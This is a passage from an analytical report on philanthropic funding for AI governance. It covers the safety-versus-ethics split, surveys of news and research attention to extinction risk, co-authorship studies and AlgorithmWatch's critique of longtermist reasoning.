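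It is hard to tell how much of the money was new. The joint statement described the ten foundations as "collectively contributing more than $200 million", but called its examples "ongoing work" that built on years of investment. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said the ten already "have $200 million invested in this field". The Mozilla Foundation (2023) wrote that it was joining a coalition "to invest $200 million", which suggests future spending, and the Kapor Foundation wrote that the ten were "collectively deploying $200 million in grants". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the sum among new grant awards. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had already begun making grants.

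These descriptions are compatible if the total included both existing and planned commitments. But the joint statement did not break the sum down by foundation or set a date for spending it. A charity that read about the pledge could not have worked out how much money was still available.

Some members' later work is easier to trace. By early 2025, Omidyar Network had supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's restructuring, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The same article describes the share of all philanthropy that went to governing technology as "only a tiny sliver". Six of the ten members later joined Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition described in *Ten Foundations Pledge $500M to Shape AI Around People, Not Profit* (Almeida, 2026).

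A foundation that decides to work on present harms still faces difficult choices. *How Philanthropy Can Use the “AI Moment” to Build More Just Futures* (Johnson and Shevin, 2025) describes a philanthropy-funded plan in Minnesota to use government records to predict which children might later come into contact with the police. The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a community group, responded with accounts from hundreds of listening sessions where parents and students described being profiled and over-policed at school. Officials dropped the model and set up a board to give affected people a lasting say.

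Shevin had managed a technology fund at the Ford Foundation. She and Johnson complain that funders have since shown little interest in helping other communities do the same, while still paying for "positive use cases for AI". Both the model's backers and its opponents wanted to help children alive at the time, so a funder could not have used either the speed question or the time question to choose between them.

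### A split with a good deal of overlap

The two pools differed more in emphasis than in doctrine. Open Society's statement on the pledge mentioned racially biased "risk scoring" that needlessly keeps people in prison, but also future economic upheaval and job losses. Omidyar Network wrote about steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Packard gave to both pools. In October 2023 it contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which had more than $10 million for research and whose other backers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of effective altruism. A few days later Packard was one of the ten foundations that stood with Harris. In 2024 it gave Horizon $75,000.

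Some grantees also received money from both sides. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems make decisions and releases its models openly, has had grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network. Politico learned of the RAND researcher's licensing proposal through an email to several members of Omidyar Network, so people on the two sides were at least writing to each other.

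Neither pool fits the two-camp picture well on the question of speed. Open Philanthropy funded people who advocated licensing, which would slow some developers down, but it had also given $30 million to OpenAI, and its main donor owned part of Anthropic. Zwetsloot described the debate to the Chronicle better than most reporters did. He said that some people want to move faster, that others are worried and want to "move slower and regulate", and that the worried people disagree about which risks come first. But he too assumed that worried people want to go slower. A foundation can pay for lawsuits over biased software, or for tests of dangerous models, without taking a position on how soon the next model should appear.

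### How many groups had ties to effective altruism

Lucy Bernholz, a scholar of philanthropy at Stanford University, tried to measure how much of the field effective altruism had captured. In the summer of 2023, she and a student listed 167 organisations working on AI described as "trustworthy", "safe", "responsible" or "ethical", including companies, university labs and informal groups. Bernholz (2023) reported in *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society*, her annual forecast for 2024, that 16 of them, or 10%, had explicit connections to effective altruism. Among the 66 that were clearly nonprofits with philanthropic funding, she put the share at 25%.

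The number of EA groups is nearly the same in both figures. Sixteen out of 167 is 9.6%, and 16 out of 66 is 24%, so the second figure appears to assume that every EA-linked organisation was one of the 66 nonprofits. If four of the 16 were companies, the share among nonprofits would be 12 out of 66, or 18%. The higher percentage is more relevant to a foundation that wants to know who else is funding nonprofits, while the lower one gives a better idea of how many organisations of any kind were working on the subject.

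Readers interested in the "doomer" story might find a third denominator more useful: only the groups that study catastrophe. Bernholz's list combined these with groups that study bias. Effective altruism would presumably account for far more than a quarter of the catastrophe category and very little of the bias category, so its share of the full list depends partly on how many AI ethics groups the student found.

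Deciding what counts as a link is also difficult. Bernholz counted only explicit links, and she noted that effective altruists had more reason to hide their connections after the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of the movement's best-known donors. Hidden links would make her figure too low. She also noted that the same people often fill several roles at several EA organisations, which makes the movement look bigger than it may be. EleutherAI received money from both pools, so it would be hard to classify under any rule. The Stanford lab that hosted the database closed in 2024, as Bernholz (2024) reported in the next edition.

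We can infer little about dollars from the number of organisations. If the 16 EA-linked groups were all nonprofits with $10 million each, and the other 50 nonprofits had $1 million each, the EA groups would make up 24% of the organisations and hold 76% of the money. If the budgets were the other way round, they would still make up 24% of the organisations but hold about 3% of the money.

Real budgets varied at least that much. CSET's two grants from Open Philanthropy came to about half of the $200 million that the ten foundations announced, whereas EleutherAI's annual budget is under $3 million. The main grants that Politico named, from OpenAI's in 2017 to RAND's in 2023, total about $150 million. That total leaves out other grants and includes some biosecurity work, and the $200 million has no clear time period, so the comparison is very rough. Still, it suggests that grants from one couple's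 fortune were of the same order as the combined AI commitments of ten well-known foundations, which no one would guess from a share of 10% or 25%.

Influence is even harder to measure. Raji thought effective altruists had an advantage partly because they were "so organized" and agreed with each other. In late September 2023, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, but she described their alliance as loose and badly outmatched. Industry outspent both sides on lobbying. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on it in 2023, according to OpenSecrets data in an article reposted by a forum user, Espiritdescali. The Mozilla Foundation spent $120,000, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $80,000.

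### What warnings of extinction do for the industry

Bernholz also argued that the AI industry's warnings of existential harm serve the industry in at least three ways. They make companies look as though they care, when the companies may simply want to shape regulation. They draw attention away from the present and towards a possible future that the industry itself is building. And they keep the public from seeing the possibility of a future that doesn't rest on the industry's assumptions.

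This argument is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be right even if every executive who gives one is sincere. It fits Altman fairly well. He signed the statement on extinction and urged Congress to license advanced AI, which critics saw as a way to protect OpenAI from competitors. Bernholz also pointed out that the summits and friendly public statements of 2023 had produced only voluntary promises.

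It works less well for people who have nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed the same statement as Altman. Bernholz mentions Bengio's article on catastrophic risk in her notes, where she complains that writers like him expect nonprofits to solve a problem that is harming nonprofits too. She is criticizing his remedy and doesn't question his motives. A company may gain some respectability when its chief executive's name appears next to Bengio's, but this hardly shows that Bengio is wrong about the risk.

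The charge of distraction, by contrast, does not depend on whether an executive or a professor is speaking, since talk of extinction could crowd out talk of biased software in either case. But Bernholz offered little evidence that it does, and a RAND spokesperson told Politico that analysts can and should study both. The charge of closing off other futures seems weakest against people who want governments to forbid AGI. They are asking for a future that no AI company wants, even if they share the companies' belief that AGI may be close.

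Open Philanthropy is an intermediate case. Moskovitz had promised any gains from Anthropic to charity, so he would not get richer if the company prospered, but his philanthropy would have more to spend. Friendships and marriages can also bias people, which a pledge about profits doesn't address. These are good reasons to check the funder's claims carefully, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

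### Part charity, part company

Bernholz suspected that the more important story was about organisations rather than AI. She called many groups on her list hybrids, because one name covered a nonprofit, a business and some research partnerships, and donors mixed grants with investments. One possible reason, she suggested, is that founders are hedging because nobody knows which business model will work. Other possible reasons are that a nonprofit can lend a company a good reputation, or publish some information while the company keeps the rest, and that complicated structures are harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

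US private foundations must publish their grants and may not enrich their insiders, but a wealthy donor's limited liability company can give to charity, invest and fund politics with much less disclosure. Bernholz argued that hybrids combine profit, politics and policy influence "in ways that evade laws on disclosure and self-dealing". If she is right, regulators who examine each part separately will miss how the parts work together.

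The events of late 2023 support much of this. Five AI companies channeled money into Senate offices through a respected scientific charity, apparently without breaking any rule. At OpenAI, the charity's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Her claim about secrecy is weaker, at least for the fellowships, since reporters traced most of the money within about a year.

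People who do not fear extinction use hybrids too. Bernholz noted that effective altruists had not invented the model, and pointed to the Koch brothers' political network. Two of the ten foundations soon provided another example by investing in Anthropic. In early 2024, Ford committed $5 million and Omidyar Network $1.5 million to buy shares in the company, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation committed $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. They bought the shares from the bankrupt estate of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

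Omidyar Network (2024) said that after the "governance failures at OpenAI" it hoped investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect it. Its head, Mike Kubzansky, mainly wanted workers to have a say when companies adopt AI. The three foundations together accounted for less than 1% of the sale, and Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that they were "under no illusions" about their influence. The investors recognised that their reputations might make the company look better than it deserved, and each was willing to sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its values.

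If a financial interest in Anthropic casts doubt on Open Philanthropy's views about AI, it must also cast some doubt on Ford's and Omidyar's. The amounts matter, and $5 million is very little to a foundation with $16 billion. But a critic who raises this doubt only about people who fear extinction isn't really worried about conflicts of interest.

### Mozilla's third group

Some of these funders objected to the two-camp framing before the OpenAI dispute began. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, published on 7 November 2023, Mark Surman and Camille François complained that the excitement around the British summit had made AI sound like "a binary choice: unbridled optimism, or existential fear". They wrote that foundations, think tanks, researchers and activists had promoted a third view for years, weighing AI's actual risks and benefits, but were often missing from headlines.

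They wanted regulation that protects people from harm and holds companies responsible for it, open markets in which small firms and nonprofits can compete, and open-source AI. They praised President Biden's executive order of the previous week for dealing with present risks while exploring longer-term ones. They liked the summit less, because it relied on companies to regulate themselves and considered licensing.

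This third group had members, money and a programme, but it was not neutral between the other two. Surman and François warned that some people were using "the fear of existential risk" to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI. On open-source AI, Mozilla was closer to the accelerationists, many of whom also favoured open models, than to the safety researchers who feared that nobody could recall a dangerous model after its release.

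Mozilla also had an interest in how open-source AI was regulated. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser, and the statement listed Mozilla.ai, a sister venture, among the organisations working on open-source models. Mozilla is a hybrid by Bernholz's definition, and open-source rules would affect its business as licensing would affect OpenAI's. Surman and François may well have been right that open models make AI easier to scrutinise. They had also just signed a letter on openness and safety with more than 1,500 other people, some of whom, they wrote, usually disagreed with one another.

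## Research on where the camps differ and whether they compete for attention

People who work on present harms often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public and politicians from those harms. Bernholz made this complaint about the AI industry in 2023. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI companies of flooding public debate with possible future risks. If the complaint is right, a foundation that funds work on extinction risk does some harm to everyone who works on biased software or surveillance, even if it also does good.

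The argument has three premises:

1. The public, funders and legislators have a limited amount of attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes a substantial share of it.
3. Most of that share would otherwise have gone to present harms.

It follows that present harms get less than they would if people talked less about extinction.

The first premise requires the time and money available for AI's dangers to be roughly fixed, not just finite. It would be false if alarm about one danger led people to spend more on all of them. Researchers can test the second premise by measuring shares of news coverage, research papers or grants. The third is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. If a donor who pays for research on extinction would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the donation takes nothing from work on biased software. Experiments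 can help test this premise, as can records of donors or legislators dropping one subject for the other.

### How much attention extinction gets

Existential risk received fairly little news coverage, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact of AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them, societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, nearly twice as often as existential risks. Environmental damage appeared in 1.86%.

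These figures cover only articles in English and rely on a language model's sorting. Allaham and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the model had put about 15% of the impacts in an irrelevant category. A count of articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people read. The articles studied end almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the share may well be higher now.

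Academic research at first seems to support the distraction argument more. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. AI safety, which they defined as work on controlling and securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, just ahead of AI ethics at 6.0%. They conclude that safety is overshadowing ethics.

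Their own counts don't show that safety research has displaced ethics, though. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers at the conferences rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety and ethics together grew from about 5% of papers to about 12%, so it was other subjects that lost share. These numbers can't show whether ethics would have grown even faster if safety had been less fashionable.

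Little of this safety research is about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy AI, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Most covered the inner workings of models, attacks that reveal their weaknesses, or ways to train them to behave better.

Silva and Oduro make a stronger point about what safety researchers overlook. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions account for some of this, because they told the models to file most work on social bias under ethics. But several of the ethics papers found that filters for toxic language, and the training meant to make models safe, harm speakers of African American English, so someone who read only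 the safety literature could easily miss a defect in the field's methods.

### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The best test of the third premise is a set of three online experiments on public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, report them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The February experiment had 3,000 people in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

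One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

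The table gives the effects of reading the extinction headlines. The P values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
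| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Six of the last seven effects are positive, though most of those six are too small to distinguish from zero. The seven effects should have been negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

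The exception was the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and found a small change in the other direction. A calculation from its P value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But only the second study had British participants, so it would be worth repeating in the United Kingdom.

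Participants answered just after reading five headlines, so the experiments are limited evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation with one grant left to make or a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is reasonable advice for the public but doesn't tell us how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

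Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion also covers only one direction, as a reader pointed out under *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post. Talk of present harms could still draw attention away from extinction. The post argues that something like this has happened in Washington, where the Trump administration came to dislike the word "safety" because it associated the word with AI ethics. That is one observer's impression, but it suggests that both groups can feel crowded out.

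*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up, though it addressed the different question of which warnings make people want to act. It tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The paper also notes that few people searched the web for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

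Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and advocacy organisations and take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If people who fear extinction follow that advice, they will draw more attention to present harms, though some ethics researchers may resent the motive.

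### Companies, legislators and budgets

Much of the distraction argument is about institutions, where the evidence is weaker on both sides. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews by its supporters. In their version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. A second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

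They find the causal claims especially weak. The success of ChatGPT explains both the fear and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers. Against the claim that companies turn discussion towards the future, they cite Google, which took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". On legislation, they point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in September 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

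They also doubt the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and a rule that addresses current harms may also reduce future risks. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while one worried about catastrophe might think that a waste of effort.

Their point about investment is persuasive, but their point about politicians relies heavily on a few decisions and may be out of date. Silva and Oduro cite 2025 measures from the governors of California and New York as signs that policy has shifted towards catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That is no reason to reject the analysis, but it does come partly from a party to the dispute.

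A more modest criticism than the one Swoboda and colleagues refute is that talk of extinction is useful to technology executives, even if it does not cause their power. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) want the two sides to cooperate, but in *Views on AI aren't binary* they accept that such talk helps companies recruit staff, attract investment and look responsible. They add that academics and charities can serve those interests without meaning to.

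The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has given it up. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his comment on the Zurich experiments, in which he distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. As evidence, he said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because he used to argue the opposite.

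AI companies' own safety frameworks may offer the best case for a distraction effect. These documents set out which dangers oblige a company to take extra precautions. According to Silva and Oduro, most of them cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not discrimination. The two exceptions they found were the frameworks of the chip company NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere. Under most frameworks, then, a model that treated Black job applicants unfairly would not trigger the same precautions as one that could help to make a weapon. But it is unclear whether the companies would have written binding rules on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction, and they might have written no rules at all.

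Evidence about grants would be the most relevant to foundations, but there is hardly any. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, but their evidence stops in 2023. The ten foundations' pledge in November 2023, and the larger coalition that six of them later joined, make a collapse in funding for work on present harms implausible. However, we can't infer from this what the foundations would have given if extinction risk had stayed out of the news.

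Effective altruists probably did not divert money from AI ethics to work on extinction. If they had never worried about AI, they would more likely have given that money to their original cause, global poverty. Foundations such as Packard, which funded both kinds of AI work, are a better place to look for competition. A researcher could follow their grants from before 2023 to see whether money for work on extinction came from the budget for AI and civil rights or from another one.

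### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, which is a separate question from whether they compete for attention. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers about other topics. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords ("pure safety"), 2,959 matched only ethics keywords ("pure ethics"), and 609 matched both ("mixed").

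They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same group. If two groups of about this size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be around 50%.

They also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Among pairs with one author from each group, 16.9% were linked, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the group labels among the same authors.

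However, the two fields overlap more than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, but it is unclear how the calculation treated them. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Those two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if everyone belongs to one side or the other, which suggests that the calculation either left mixed authors out or assigned them to a side. The keywords are also crude, with "testing" counting towards safety and "copyright" towards ethics.

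Another of their results complicates the picture of two closed communities. They could connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers within five steps, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The difference between the two percentages fits Raji's impression that effective altruists were better organised.

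Roytburg and Miller warn that the link between the two fields depends on a few people and would be fragile if they left. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a small number of prolific authors who would connect almost any two groups in the network, whether or not they care about bringing safety and ethics together.

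Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other without collaborating. Still, only 9.5% of the papers used both vocabularies. Neither field has much reason to study questions such as whether safety training makes a model treat some dialects unfairly, so a foundation that wants this research may have to commission it.

### What the disagreements are about

Knowing whether these disputes come from different values or different expectations would help funders, since research can sometimes change expectations. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies this question using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. The paper first circulated in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

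Two language models separately broke down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and their premises, and a third checked the results against the source and decided on a final version. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. They labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two people reviewed 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

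Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, excluding pairs from a single speaker, and had the models look for premises that contradicted each other. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers resolved a root disagreement.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, have nearly the same goals but disagree about what AI will do and what could prevent a disaster. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

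That was typical of the argument about extinction, where causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. On jobs, forecasts were the largest category, at 47.8%, and values made up only 6.7%. On AI's effect on human relationships, causal claims were the largest category, but values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, because guests differed over whether an artificial companion can provide the kind of connection that matters. That topic had fewer speakers, so its figures are less certain.

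This is encouraging for funders of research on extinction risk. Evidence about whether safeguards keep pace with new models, for instance, bears directly on the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. But the study compares optimists and pessimists about a given risk, not the safety and ethics camps. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched and believes that biased software is ruining lives would count as an optimist about extinction. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether values explain why that person and Yampolskiy would fund different things.

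Bristow and colleagues think values are part of the explanation. They reject the picture of two camps but accept four real differences between the ethics and safety communities. The most important is probably how likely each thinks AI systems are to escape human control, because many other disputes depend on it. The second is moral, since safety research mainly reflects the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

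The other two differences are in the researchers' backgrounds and their views of developers' responsibility. Ethics researchers come largely from work on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology, while many safety researchers come from a close-knit community concerned with existential risk. As a result, the two groups often talk past each other. Ethics researchers think the people who build AI have considerable control over its effects and should answer for them. Safety researchers are more inclined to see developers as caught in a race that none of them can stop alone.

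Bristow and colleagues still call the binary false, because people's views on other questions do not line up with it. Their examples are whether open-source models are dangerous, whether anyone can measure intelligence, and whether AI companies' power is undemocratic. Both communities distrust the companies and support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues also worry that people who keep hearing about two hostile camps will join one or the other. They offer no measurements of their own, but the many mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network lend their view some support.

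The moral difference matters most to a funder with a fixed budget, such as a foundation choosing between the law clinic and the team of model testers. Better forecasts might persuade its trustees that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, or one in a million, and either estimate should affect their decision. But two trustees who both accept the 10% estimate could still vote differently if one thinks the foundation's first duty is to people who are already suffering and have nobody else to turn to.

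## What civil society organisations say in their own documents

Campaigners' own documents are a better guide to what they want than newspapers, which tend to sort them by the most striking thing they have said about AI. Anyone who writes a programme has to say who should do what. The positions of seven organisations, from a Berlin watchdog to the Catholic Church, show how much of their programmes is about how fast AI should be developed.

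### AlgorithmWatch's quarrel with longtermism

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how companies and governments use automated decisions. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), opens by criticising AI debates as "polarized by extreme optimism and pessimism". But it directs most of its criticism at one side, discussing effective altruism and longtermism for pages and mentioning Andreessen only in a footnote.

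One of its charges is technological determinism, the assumption that technology advances along a fixed path whatever anyone decides. People start by saying that AGI might arrive, then stop mentioning the uncertainty and treat its arrival as a given in every other decision. Loi and colleagues think AGI should instead be treated as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided like others".

Loi and colleagues find this habit among optimists and pessimists alike. Optimists expect AGI to solve humanity's other problems, for example by making fusion power commercially viable, so they see no need to worry about the electricity data centres use today. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or does nothing for a town short of water. Pessimists expect a danger so great that it dwarfs every other problem. In both cases the debate turns to how to align a superintelligence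 with human values, "given that it is coming", and citizens lose the chance to say what kinds of AI they want and who should build them.

This is a fair description of Altman, whom the paper quotes as "confident we know how to build AGI". It is much less fair to people who want to stop AGI. A footnote cites an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for about two decades, as an example of determinism in "a more pessimist tone". But the article's title includes the words "We Need to Shut it All Down", and he would have had little reason to write it if he thought AGI was inevitable.

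AlgorithmWatch's criticism is harder to apply to the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Loi and colleagues quote their 2025 argument that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt". That is a forecast, and a forecaster can expect something without thinking it is inevitable. But a funder who read the forecast and paid only for preparations, without asking whether anyone should build the technology, would be making the mistake that AlgorithmWatch describes.

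Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of false precision when they multiply probabilities by stakes. Suppose one grant would build a hospital that saves 10,000 lives, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, the second grant saves eight lives on average, far fewer than the hospital. If a quadrillion possible future people count too, it saves a million lives on average, a hundred times as many as the hospital. Loi and colleagues object that numbers like these would also outweigh respect for human rights.

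They also distrust the probabilities. Nobody can measure how often civilisations survive building AGI the way one can measure how often a coin lands heads, by repeating the trial many times. Researchers who survey AI scientists about the arrival of human-level AI are collecting personal judgements. Loi and colleagues mention one estimate of about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, and note that researchers who attempt such estimates themselves call them "subjective".

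Loi and colleagues' most original point is that relying on calculation may give too much weight to dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI system that pursues the wrong goals, yet longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

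But "about as plausible" is also a subjective probability, with no more data behind it than the estimates AlgorithmWatch criticises. Anyone who sets priorities has to make such judgements, including people who would rather not put numbers on them. AlgorithmWatch can still fairly ask funders not to treat the numbers as measurements.

### The reply from people who fear extinction

The objection about infinite futures does not apply well to people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely. LessWrong user RobertM made this point in a comment on the Cosmos Institute's launch announcement, which had raised a similar objection. RobertM, who is not a longtermist, wrote that multiplying by infinity is not the "core argument" for rationalists, longtermists or effective altruists. RobertM also reported never having met anyone working on the problem who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and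 said most of those RobertM had met put it between 5% and about 99.5%.

Those estimates come from arguments about how capable future systems will be compared with people, and what motivations they will have if developers keep building them as they do now. At 5%, the expected loss among people alive today is 400 million lives, so even someone who cared only about their own children could take the risk seriously.

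This solves the infinity problem but doesn't explain where the numbers come from. Estimates range from 5% to 99.5% among people who have mostly read the same arguments, which suggests that the arguments don't settle the figure. People who think AI risk is negligible also generally work on something else, so those who work on it consider it substantial, as you would expect.

A foundation also needs to know how much a particular grant would reduce the risk, which RobertM doesn't estimate. To match the hospital without counting future people, a grant would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 800,000. Nobody has measured such an effect for any grant. False precision seems more dangerous here than in estimates of the risk itself, because a small error in guessing a tiny effect can reverse the ranking.

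### Rights, neutrality and the long term

Loi and colleagues have a deeper objection that better numbers wouldn't resolve. They argue that a plan to prevent extinction can take a political side, even though nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Lives are easier to add up than dignity, so a method that works by adding things up will favour utilitarians. They appeal to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of rights as side-constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a large benefit elsewhere does not justify violating somebody's basic rights.

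That objection has most force against governments. If a state proposed to monitor every programmer's computer to prevent a catastrophe, a side-constraint on violating rights could rule out the plan however large the expected benefit. The objection is less useful to a grantmaker. A foundation violates nobody's rights by funding a team of model testers instead of a law clinic, so its trustees still have to weigh one grant against the other.

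Loi and colleagues say they nevertheless take long-term risks seriously, and their paper offers some evidence of this. They accept longtermism's "valid moral claim" that future people matter. In a footnote, they say that OpenAI and Anthropic "appropriately prioritize" testing whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AlgorithmWatch would therefore presumably approve of some of the testing that Open Philanthropy's grantees do. In the same footnote, they complain about the resources going to "more speculative scenarios", which, judging by the job advertisements they cite, seems to mean research on misaligned AI.

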